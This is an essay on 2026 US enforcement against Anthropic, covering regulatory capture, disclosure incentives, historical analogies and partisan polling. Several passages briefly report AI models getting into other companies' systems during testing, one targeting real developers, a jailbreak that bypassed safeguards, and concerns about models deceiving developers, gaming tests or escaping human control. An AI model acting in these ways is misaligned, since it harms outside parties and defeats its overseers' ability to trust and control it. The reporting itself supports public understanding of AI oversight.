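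This is a good answer about start-ups, but Anthropic also competes with Meta, which is far above the threshold and has released models that anyone can download. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would be easy for Anthropic to follow, because it keeps its models on its own servers, but almost impossible for a company that lets people download them. A revenue exemption doesn't remove that kind of advantage. When Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, Amodei said he wanted rules that left room for open models while dealing with their particular risks (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He didn't say what those rules would be.

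Kahn's more general objection to Sacks is that rules may be worth having even if they give large companies some advantage. Food safety rules, for example, are easier for big restaurant chains to follow, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and its diners are better off with the rules.

People also argue about whether Anthropic's leaders believe what they say. Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that they "aren't faking it", and Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that the investor defended the company. But a sincere company can still write a rule that suits it, perhaps without noticing. Sacks is not a neutral judge either. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether his charge was hypocritical, since he and other White House advisers came from wealthy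 Silicon Valley interests themselves.

Better evidence came in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports a 45-day limit, a computing power threshold and a $500 million revenue test. So Anthropic was still trying to spare small companies.

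Safety advocates objected that Anthropic was trying to spare itself with its AI bill. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the bill would not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The court would give no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. Evaluators could certify themselves, and LawAI researcher Charlie Bullock expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits. The bill would also override several state laws on frontier AI. Hashim thought it was better than its main competitor, the FRONTIER Act, on companies' security and the risks of automated AI research.

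Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and "should be guarded against abuse". He agreed that the standard mustn't be so high that the power never gets used, and promised to revise the parts on state law. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and rejects this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court quickly afterwards, because some AI disasters could be permanent.

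The draft bill contains rules that a large developer could meet rather easily and a blocking power that officials would struggle to use. That supports a charge of self-interest, though not Sacks's charge that Anthropic sought strict rules only it could meet. The bill looks more like Stigler's kind of capture, in which an industry gets a regulator it can accept.

Selective enforcement probably contributed to this. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the bill to protect itself after an unpredictable administration had targeted it. After June, Anthropic could cite its own recent experience to defend high hurdles as protection against officials with grudges. An unfair action against one developer can therefore weaken the general power that safety advocates want, because it gives the whole industry a respectable argument against that power.

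### A coalition against one company

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning about it, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying "for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

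The signatories are an unusual mix. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed, as did leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. Other signatories include Thomas Wolf, whose company, Hugging Face, depends on models that people can download, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs River AI. The head of the Authors Guild, several famous mathematicians and the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart signed too.

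Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, acknowledged that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Hendrycks has advised xAI on safety for a salary of one dollar. Most of the academics have no obvious commercial interest, and a coalition this broad is hard to dismiss as a competitor's front.

Unlike Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers, however, these signatories don't want the same law. They can sign together because the phrase "self-serving regulation" fits opposite complaints. The Center for AI Safety complains that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, while an accelerationist can read the phrase as Sacks's complaint that Anthropic wanted too much regulation. If Congress asked the signatories what to do about Anthropic, some would ask for a ban on self-improving AI and others would ask Congress to leave the industry alone.

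The signatories also single out Anthropic for conduct that the statement's introduction attributes to other companies too, describing "Anthropic and its rivals" as racing to build superintelligence. They justify this by saying that only Anthropic sells itself as the safe choice. That is a fair reason to criticise its advertising, and the warning was of some use to investors about to buy its shares. But it doesn't show that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals, and the Future of Life Institute, whose founder Max Tegmark signed the statement, had ranked Anthropic first for safety that summer.

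*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A company with the best precautions could still pose the greatest risk if its AI were also the most advanced. Responding to criticism of Anthropic in general, a spokesperson said the company is trying to show that developers can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its competitors will compete on safety too.

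The signatories asked people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power, but they didn't ask officials to act against it. A hostile official could still quote them and leave out the words "and its rivals". The Center for AI Safety had declined to endorse the June order, but it made the next such order easier to justify by naming a single company without naming a remedy, whether or not the Center would approve of that order.

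## How enforcement changes what companies disclose

AI developers are usually the first to learn about faults in their models, although rivals and outside testers find some. A developer's staff see the model before anyone else, test it without safeguards and watch how customers misuse it. Safety oversight therefore depends on developers disclosing what they find, and a developer that expects to be punished for disclosure may keep quiet.

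### When a company gains by speaking up

A company discloses a danger voluntarily when

*G* > (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *C*

Here *G* is what the company expects to gain from disclosing, such as trust or outside help with a fix. Officials punish the company with probability *p*₁ if it discloses and *p*₀ if it stays silent, and *C* is the cost of the punishment. "Punishment" covers any costly response, fair or unfair, because the company loses sales either way.

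Suppose a developer discovers that users can bypass one of its safeguards. Disclosing this would benefit the developer by 6 units, and a three-week shutdown would harm it by 100. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Chance of shutdown if silent | Chance if it discloses | Expected cost of disclosing | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials usually respond calmly to reports | 5% | 9% | 4 | Discloses |
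| Officials have just punished a company that was open | 5% | 25% | 20 | Stays silent |
| The same, but officials also test every model themselves | 22% | 25% | 3 | Discloses |
| The same as the second row, but a shutdown lasts four days and costs 20 | 5% | 25% | 4 | Discloses |

Testing every model makes a shutdown more likely, but it removes most of the reason to hide a fault, because officials would probably find it anyway. Keeping shutdowns short also makes companies less likely to hide faults. So officials can be strict without discouraging disclosure, as long as staying silent does little to protect a company.

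Under selective enforcement, the numbers differ from company to company. A developer on good terms with officials may still be in the first row when a rival that officials dislike has dropped to the second. The rule also leaves out the option of not running the test, in which case the company has no result it could be blamed for hiding.

### Whether Anthropic's warnings made it a target

Anthropic had warned the public about its own models more loudly than its competitors had about theirs. In April it announced that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. In its June launch post, it said Mythos 5 had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". Three days later it had to switch the model off. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* concludes that being the safety-conscious lab makes a company a target of the state rather than protecting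 it.

The warnings probably made officials more nervous. A jailbreak is more alarming when the developer calls its model the strongest in the world than when it has said little. But Amazon, not Anthropic, supplied the report that set off the order. Officials also knew about Mythos from direct contact. According to the summary-judgment order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using it by April. To avoid attention, Anthropic would have had to keep Mythos secret from the government as well as the public.

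The government official quoted by Lawrence gave a different reason, saying that Anthropic's reaction to concerns about Fable had damaged the government's trust. On this account, other developers have reason to act quickly when officials contact them, but no reason to be less candid.

Openness also helped Anthropic for a while. On 17 April, six weeks after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, Dario Amodei held talks with senior White House officials about working together on Mythos. Anthropic called the talks "productive and constructive". A rival might conclude from this episode that warnings help a company's business until someone finds a jailbreak.

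Defenders of the June order have a good reply to the complaint that it punished honesty. The purpose of disclosure is to let others act on the hazards a company admits. A carmaker that reports faulty brakes still has to recall the cars. If admitting a danger gave a company immunity, the most dangerous developers would gain the most from confessing and carrying on.

Whether an admission can justify enforcement depends on what the company admitted, though. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic pointed out that it had said at the launch that no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It added that treating narrow jailbreaks as grounds for withdrawal would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A general admission like this applies to every developer's models, so it can't justify stopping just one of them. A specific finding can justify stopping a model if it shows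 that users can do something seriously harmful with it.

Officials discourage candour most when they treat a less candid company better. If they respond to one developer's admission by checking its rivals for the same hazard, the rivals gain little by saying nothing. In June, officials instead left a rival's model, GPT-5.5, on sale.

The Pentagon dispute is a clearer example of officials penalising a safety warning. Amodei had objected to using Claude in lethal autonomous warfare because of how Anthropic's models behaved, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". Hegseth called the concerns understandable but pointed out that other vendors had never raised them. A supplier whose model fails in the same way could conclude that it is better off not disclosing the failures, and soldiers and civilians would then bear the risk.

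### Evidence of chilled speech

Judge Lin's test for retaliation required only that the Pentagon's conduct would deter an ordinary speaker. The government didn't dispute that it would, so she didn't need to find that anyone had actually stopped speaking.

Lin's order cites a brief in which 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the sanctions would discourage open debate among those who best understand the technology's potential for "catastrophic misuse". It also cites trade associations' reports that their members, who are government contractors, feared similar treatment without any findings or process. According to the order, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

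Civil liberties groups that disagree about much else, including the Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, made the same prediction about business in general. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), they argued that letting the sanction stand would signal that the government would punish anyone who disagreed with it.

Most of this evidence shows commercial fear. A customer who drops Anthropic hasn't necessarily censored itself, but its departure makes speaking out more expensive for Anthropic and any company watching. The employees predicted a chill in a public court filing that criticised the government. Lin's evidence of chilled speech doesn't include a company that withheld a safety finding, but such a company would be hard to find because it would also hide that it had withheld something.

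### What officials and the public have learned since

Developers now give US officials more notice, but the change began before the June order. In May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluate their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in 2024. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), says developers frequently hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets officials see the worst a model can do.

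The order pushed Anthropic further. The company promised earlier access to its new models and agreed to show the government its misuse reports before publishing them. These promises weren't entirely voluntary. Sobhan reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity, among other things, and said the department could reimpose them if the company broke its commitments.

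Over the same period, the government told the public less. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, citing national security, according to Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*. The Next Web reports that the White House has classified even the threshold for deciding which models its testing framework covers. The secrecy could also reduce what companies tell officials. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes an industry worry that companies not briefed on the framework won't volunteer for review because they don't know enough about it.

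In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AISI, though comparable American organisations had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that Washington would become the only place where governments review frontier AI. This matters to the public as well as to British officials, because AISI publishes many of its results and CAISI no longer does.

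Anthropic hasn't given a reason for this. The June order may have been the cause, and some British officials saw Anthropic as falling into line with the Trump administration. But Anthropic may instead have been in a hurry, or have become wary of AISI after the July test in which Mythos 5 targeted real software developers.

Developers have also kept publishing unflattering information. By early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that a model had got into another company's systems during testing, Fortune reported. In September, Anthropic published a long report on misuse of its models. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) lists some of the report's cases, including a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali and guidance software for weapons in Yemen.

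These disclosures show that developers haven't gone silent, but they are weaker evidence that a developer would reveal a danger only it knew about. When a model breaks into another company, the victim may notice, so *p*₀ is already high and the developer gains little by staying silent. A report on misuse that the developer has stopped also shows that its monitoring works. A better test would be whether a developer discloses an internal finding, made shortly before a profitable launch, that a model's safeguards don't work.

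Telling officials privately may be enough to deal with a particular jailbreak, but it is less useful for harder questions, such as whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled method for measuring this risk, and that it is hard to tell whether companies have simply trained their models to do well on the tests. She wants companies to publish the evidence so that others can develop standards from it. If fear of punishment leads developers to share evidence only with officials who publish nothing, individual launches may become safer without researchers getting better at measuring these risks.

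### Nixon and the television networks

Threatening a company can work better than punishing it, because a company that has already been sued has less to lose by offending the president. In 1971 the Justice Department was considering antitrust suits against ABC, CBS and NBC over their control of prime-time entertainment. President Nixon's taping system recorded him telling his aide Charles Colson to "keep the threat" if it would do more than the suits to improve the networks' programming.

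The networks had been anxious for some time. After meeting their executives in 1970, Colson reported that the harder he pressed CBS and NBC, the more accommodating they became. The department sued all three networks in April 1972. That October, shortly before the election, CBS's evening news ran the 14-minute first part of a report on the Watergate scandal. Colson complained to CBS's chairman, William Paley, and the network cut the second part from about 14 minutes to 8. In June 1973 Paley stopped his reporters from analysing presidential speeches immediately after they aired, but he let them resume five months later, when Nixon was much weaker.

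Antitrust was only one of the networks' worries. Their stations also needed federal broadcasting licences, and Paley had his own objections to the Watergate report. Officials did make the networks more cautious, but CBS still broadcast both parts. The antitrust case was also plausible. A judge dismissed the suits in 1974 in a dispute over access to Nixon's papers, but the department filed them again after Nixon resigned, and the networks settled between 1976 and 1980.

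### Ant Group after Jack Ma's speech

On 24 October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, gave a speech in Shanghai accusing China's banks of having a pawnshop mentality and its regulators of stifling innovation. His financial company, Ant Group, was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale the next day. Ma was not seen in public for almost three months. In April 2021, regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power.

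The regulators had a serious concern about Ant. It arranged a huge volume of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks would bear most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying. They were already preparing tighter rules before Ma's speech, which probably had more effect on when and how harshly they acted than on whether they acted.

Shares in Alibaba, which owned a third of Ant, fell 8% in New York on the day of the suspension, cutting its market value by more than $60 billion. But venture capital investment in China rose from about $87 billion in 2020 to a record $131 billion in 2021, according to the data company Preqin, as money moved into computer chips and other industries that Beijing favoured. It fell sharply in 2022, when China also had long lockdowns and interest rates were rising around the world. These totals are consistent with investors moving away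 from businesses that might offend the government, but they don't show a general flight of capital.

Executives became more careful too. In May 2021 Wang Xing, who runs the delivery company Meituan, posted an old poem about an emperor who burned books, and some readers took it as criticism of the government. He deleted it and said he had been thinking about competitors, but Meituan lost about $26 billion of its market value in two days. Investors sold because they expected a penalty for the poem, though officials hadn't imposed one. An AI company with publicly traded shares now faces the same risk when its executives speak publicly.

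Ma was criticising regulators and CBS was reporting on a president, whereas an AI company that discloses a safety problem is admitting that its own product is dangerous. The company already has commercial reasons to keep the problem quiet, so a smaller threat might be enough to silence it.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and just missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

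The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a scheme for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than 2 million reports.

NASA removes names before it shares a report, and the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone, except over accidents and crimes. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days also usually avoids a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of it another way. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found to have committed another violation in the previous five years. Reporting an honest mistake therefore makes punishment less likely, so *p*₁ is lower than *p*₀ and even a pilot who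 gains nothing else has a reason to report.

The FAA can ground an aircraft type because of a fault that pilots reported and still spare those pilots from punishment. Regulators can therefore reward disclosure without tolerating the hazard it reveals.

AI developers would be harder to protect than pilots. They are so few that removing a company's name from a report would seldom hide its identity. A developer also loses revenue whenever officials withdraw its model, even if they impose no penalty, whereas a pilot who keeps his licence loses little when the FAA grounds a plane. AI also has no equivalent of NASA. CAISI, which receives many of the developers' most sensitive findings, is part of the Commerce Department, which ordered the June shutdown. Pilots distrusted a similar arrangement in 1975.

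### Requiring disclosure by law

California and New York have both passed laws requiring AI companies to disclose safety information, rather than leaving disclosure voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish their safety plans and send state officials summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

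A legal duty to report dangers helps because companies can be penalized for staying silent. It also means that a company that reports a danger no longer stands out, because its competitors have to report theirs too.

The penalties are small, however. In the second row of the example above, the developer would lose 20 units by disclosing and gain 6, so the expected penalty for silence must be at least 14. If the state catches one concealment in five, the penalty itself must be at least 70 units, or 70% of the loss from a shutdown. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned in about eleven minutes at the $47 billion a year it was on course for in May. New York allows $3 million for repeated violations. The risk that an employee will reveal the concealment, and that customers and investors will then feel deceived, probably matters more than either fine.

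California also defines incidents narrowly. They include a catastrophe that has happened, the theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model if either hurts someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A jailbreak that hasn't harmed anyone, such as the one Amazon found, would probably not count. New York's legislature first passed a broader definition that included critical failures of technical controls if they showed an increased risk of serious harm, but the final law is closer to California's.

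Neither state can make a developer look hard for dangers, either. Companies largely choose their own assessment methods, and there are no settled methods for the most serious risks, so a company can run an undemanding assessment and still comply fully.

Neither law protects a company from the federal government. California keeps incident reports out of public records but can pass them to federal officials, and no state can stop those officials from using a report against a company they dislike. Only Congress could offer developers something like the pilots' bargain. The law would require developers to report serious dangers and heavily penalize them for hiding any. Officials who receive a prompt report could order the developer to fix the danger but could not punish it for the danger it revealed.

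## How partisan backlash forms and reverses enforcement

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Congress can't offer developers anything like the pilots' bargain unless members of both parties support it. They are less likely to support it if voters see AI enforcement as one party's quarrel with one company. Voters can come to see it that way when a party leader attacks a company, his supporters adopt his view, and the other party's supporters take the company's side. Officials may then reverse the policy when the other party takes power or when the leader's interests change.

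### How a party's endorsement changes minds

*Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) tested how far a party's endorsement can change its supporters' views of a policy. Cohen recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong feelings about welfare and had them read an invented newspaper report about a state's welfare plan. Some read about a generous plan that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus full medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. Others read about a stringent plan that paid $250 a month, with partial medical insurance, and stopped after 18 months.

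Cohen also varied which party backed the plan. In some reports 95% of House Democrats and 10% of Republicans supported it, and in others the figures were reversed. The students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| Plan and supporters | Liberals' rating | Conservatives' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
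| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberal students preferred a harsh plan from Democrats to a lavish one from Republicans, and conservative students preferred the lavish Republican plan. The students didn't think the parties had influenced them much. When Cohen asked what had shaped their opinions, they rated the details of the proposal 5.71 out of 7 and the beliefs of a typical Democrat or Republican 3.25.

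In a second study, 54 liberals preferred the generous plan (4.75) to the stringent one (3.31) when the report didn't mention the parties, as one would expect. With party labels, they preferred the Democrats' stringent plan (5.00) to the Republicans' generous one (3.20). Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare followed their party as closely as the rest. A third study, of conservatives, found the same reversal. Those who saw party labels said they had read the report as closely as those who didn't, and they remembered about as many details, so careless reading doesn't explain the reversal.

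These numbers probably overstate the effect on ordinary voters. Cohen chose committed partisans, his groups were small, and most of the reports quoted politicians' arguments, which the students may have found persuasive. In a follow-up without the quotations, learning that Democrats opposed the generous plan lowered liberals' rating of it from 5.20 to 4.07.

NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a newer study in which people relied less on their party when they had clear information about a policy. Encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. Voters had little except party cues by which to judge the June order against Anthropic, because officials published no evidence and few people can assess a jailbreak themselves.

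A president's endorsement can be an especially strong cue. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* summarises a randomised experiment by Politico and the pollster Public First. The median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month more in taxes for a bill that Trump endorsed. His opponents would forgo roughly $33 a month in savings rather than support a bill he endorsed.

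### Opinion of Anthropic after Trump's attack

The closest thing to a baseline for Anthropic is a Morning Consult poll from 25 February 2026, two days before Trump attacked the company in a social media post. The technology think tank ITIF published the results as *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). In early March, YouGov (2026), polling for the *Economist*, and the campaign group Demand Progress (2026) asked about the same issue. A fourth poll, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), named both sides of the dispute.

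| Poll | Position | Democrats who agree | Republicans who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February | Companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government disagrees | 73% | 65% |
| ITIF, 25 February | Companies should be allowed to ban uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons | 58% | 43% |
| Demand Progress, 6–8 March | Government shouldn't be able to force companies to give unrestricted access for analysing citizens' data | – | 52% |
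| YouGov, 6–9 March | Companies should be able to restrict military use | 64% | 24% |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | Anthropic is right, rather than Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | 78% | 14% |

Republican support for letting companies set limits was 43% in one poll just before Trump's post and 24% in another about ten days after it. The two pollsters asked different questions, which could explain the 19-point difference even though it resembles Cohen's result. Within the February poll alone, Republican support was 22 points lower when the question made people choose between company limits and full access for the military.

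The February poll isn't a clean baseline either, because Hegseth had already threatened Anthropic. Among Republicans who knew about the dispute, 44% thought penalising the company was necessary for national security and 39% thought it was government overreach.

In March polling, most Republicans opposed forcing AI companies to help analyse citizens' data, which is close to one of the two things Anthropic had refused to do. Yet in the same week only 14% of Republicans sided with Anthropic against Hegseth. Loyalty probably explains some of the difference, but Change Research also presented the dispute as one about national defence, where Republicans had other reasons to disagree with Anthropic. Some Trump voters told the pollster that a company that takes government money can't dictate how the government uses its product. In February, 35% of Republicans had supported deploying AI-controlled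 weapons, compared with 16% of Democrats.

Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4%. Yet Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that 65% of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. Many of them must have backed Anthropic without trusting the industry. This could cause trouble for safety advocates if Anthropic later releases a model that really should come off the market, because the voters keenest on regulating AI may assume that officials are persecuting the company again.

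Anthropic hadn't become a partisan brand by May, though. In the Harris Poll's annual ranking of company reputations (Axios, 2026), Republicans' and Democrats' scores for it differed by only one point. OpenAI's gap had grown from 1 point to 12 in two years, with Republicans rating it higher, although Trump hadn't singled it out for attack. In February, 56% of respondents told Morning Consult that they had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon dispute. People may take a side when a pollster describes the dispute, but otherwise judge Claude by whether they find it useful.

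### Opponents of regulation who cheered

People who follow AI policy closely were also tempted to judge the June order by its target. Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed warnings about AI catastrophe, blamed the order on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and added, "One reaps what one sows", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He criticized Anthropic rather than the officials, though that doesn't mean he approved of the order.

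Zvi found many social media posts arguing that Anthropic had asked for regulation and got it. Marc Andreessen had described President Biden's requirement that developers tell the government about their safety practices as an existential threat to American AI. Dean Ball complained that Andreessen now thought global export controls on American models were "based", slang for admirable. The June order was far more intrusive than anything Biden had required.

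Adam Thierer thought Anthropic had spent years inviting government control, but he argued that people should judge the order on its merits and not by a wish for "payback politics". He asked how officials expected to verify the identity of everyone who used the model. He also saw the order as part of a wider centralisation of control over AI, along with the National Security Agency's new role and talk of the government taking stakes in AI companies.

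Other free-market groups were also consistent. The R Street Institute, where Thierer works, asked whether the government now had a "kill-switch" for American labs whenever someone reported a vulnerability. The Cato Institute (2026) criticised the order the day after it took effect, citing Katie Moussouris's view that the information Fable had provided was worth far more to defenders than to attackers.

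Zvi's examples show that a government can win applause for an intervention from people who would normally oppose it, if it targets a company they dislike. The examples don't show how common this reaction was, because angry posts attract attention. Safety advocates shouldn't mistake the applause for support, because someone who enjoys seeing Anthropic punished will probably object when officials use the same power against a company he likes.

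### TikTok: a change of interest

In August 2020 President Trump ordered a ban on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, on national security grounds. Federal judges blocked the ban, and Biden withdrew the order the next year. In March 2024 the House voted 352 to 65 for a bill to remove TikTok from American app stores unless its owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Senate passed the measure the following month as part of a larger package, and Biden signed it.

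By then Trump had changed his mind. He said a ban would help Facebook, which he called an enemy of the people. He had recently met Jeff Yass, a Republican donor whose firm owned a large stake in ByteDance, though Trump said they hadn't discussed TikTok. After the election he credited the app with helping him win young voters. Biden's position was also awkward, because his campaign had joined TikTok two months before he signed the law.

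The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok law on 17 January 2025, two days before it took effect. Biden left enforcement to his successor. On his first day back in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he later extended the pause several times. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way. App stores that carried TikTok risked penalties of up to $5,000 per user, so Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to assure the companies that they had no liability.

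Voters had moved as well. In Pew's surveys, Republican support for a ban fell from 60% in March 2023 to 42% in summer 2024. Party cues, including Trump's, can't be the whole explanation, because Democratic support fell from 43% to 24% over the same period, although a Democratic president had signed the law.

The law eventually had an effect. In January 2026 ByteDance moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture and kept just under 20% of it. One of the main investors was Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison is an ally of Trump. Congress had written a strict rule with a deadline, but courts rarely make a president enforce a law, so Trump could spare the company for a year and help decide who bought it. A future law on dangerous AI models could give a president the same leverage over a developer.

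### Twitter and Media Matters: a change of power

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, already had an order against Twitter when Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. That May, Twitter had paid $150 million for targeting advertisements with phone numbers that people had provided for security, and had promised to protect users' data better. Within weeks of the purchase, Musk dismissed about half the staff, and the executives responsible for privacy and security resigned.

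The FTC, under its Democratic chair Lina Khan, asked Twitter whether it could still keep its promises. House Republicans counted more than 350 demands in less than three months. The FTC wanted internal communications about Musk and the names of journalists he had given access to company files. Republicans called this harassment of a political opponent, while Democrats defended the agency.

The FTC had a sound reason to investigate, whatever its officials thought of Musk. Khan told Congress in 2024 that Musk had ordered staff to give outside writers broad access to Twitter's systems, and that employees had stepped in to protect users' private information. But the FTC also asked for the names of journalists, which made the inquiry look political and gave Republicans a grievance they could use later.

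Trump made Andrew Ferguson chairman of the FTC in January 2025. That May the agency demanded documents from Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, as part of an investigation into whether advertisers and campaigners had illegally organised boycotts. In 2023 the group had reported that X was showing big companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. Advertisers left, and Elon Musk, who owned X, sued Media Matters. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked the FTC's demand because she thought it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

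Companies that agree among themselves to boycott a supplier can break antitrust law, so the new inquiry had some legal basis. But the FTC had much weaker grounds than in the Twitter case, where it was enforcing an order Twitter had already agreed to. Media Matters had made no such agreement and had published journalism. Ferguson might have pursued Media Matters even if Khan had left Musk alone, so the sequence doesn't prove that the first inquiry caused the second. But the earlier fight made it harder for either party to object convincingly, because each had already defended or attacked the FTC depending on whom the agency was investigating.

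### Worries that cross party lines

Voters don't simply follow their leaders on AI. Trump has opposed slowing it down, but most Republicans aren't content with its pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. The survey found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI.

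Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the same survey, 23% trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better equipped to deal with it (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Support for regulation is also bipartisan. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal review of the most advanced models before wide release, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. The Institute for Family Studies found that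 Trump voters in Republican states preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies, although Republican leaders had twice tried to stop states from regulating them.

These numbers are encouraging for safety advocates, but they come from questions about policies in general. The March polls suggest that agreement weakens once a question involves a particular company and official. Republicans' concern may also have been fading. In a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. After the order against Anthropic, YouGov found 68% and 56%. The Republican drop is weak evidence that Republicans didn't take the order as a sign that AI was dangerous, because other news could have moved the figure.

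Democrats have replaced Republicans as the party with less trust in federal AI regulation. Pew Research Center found that in 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. Advocates who ask for a federal power over AI models should therefore expect many of its supporters to become less enthusiastic when the other party wins the presidency.

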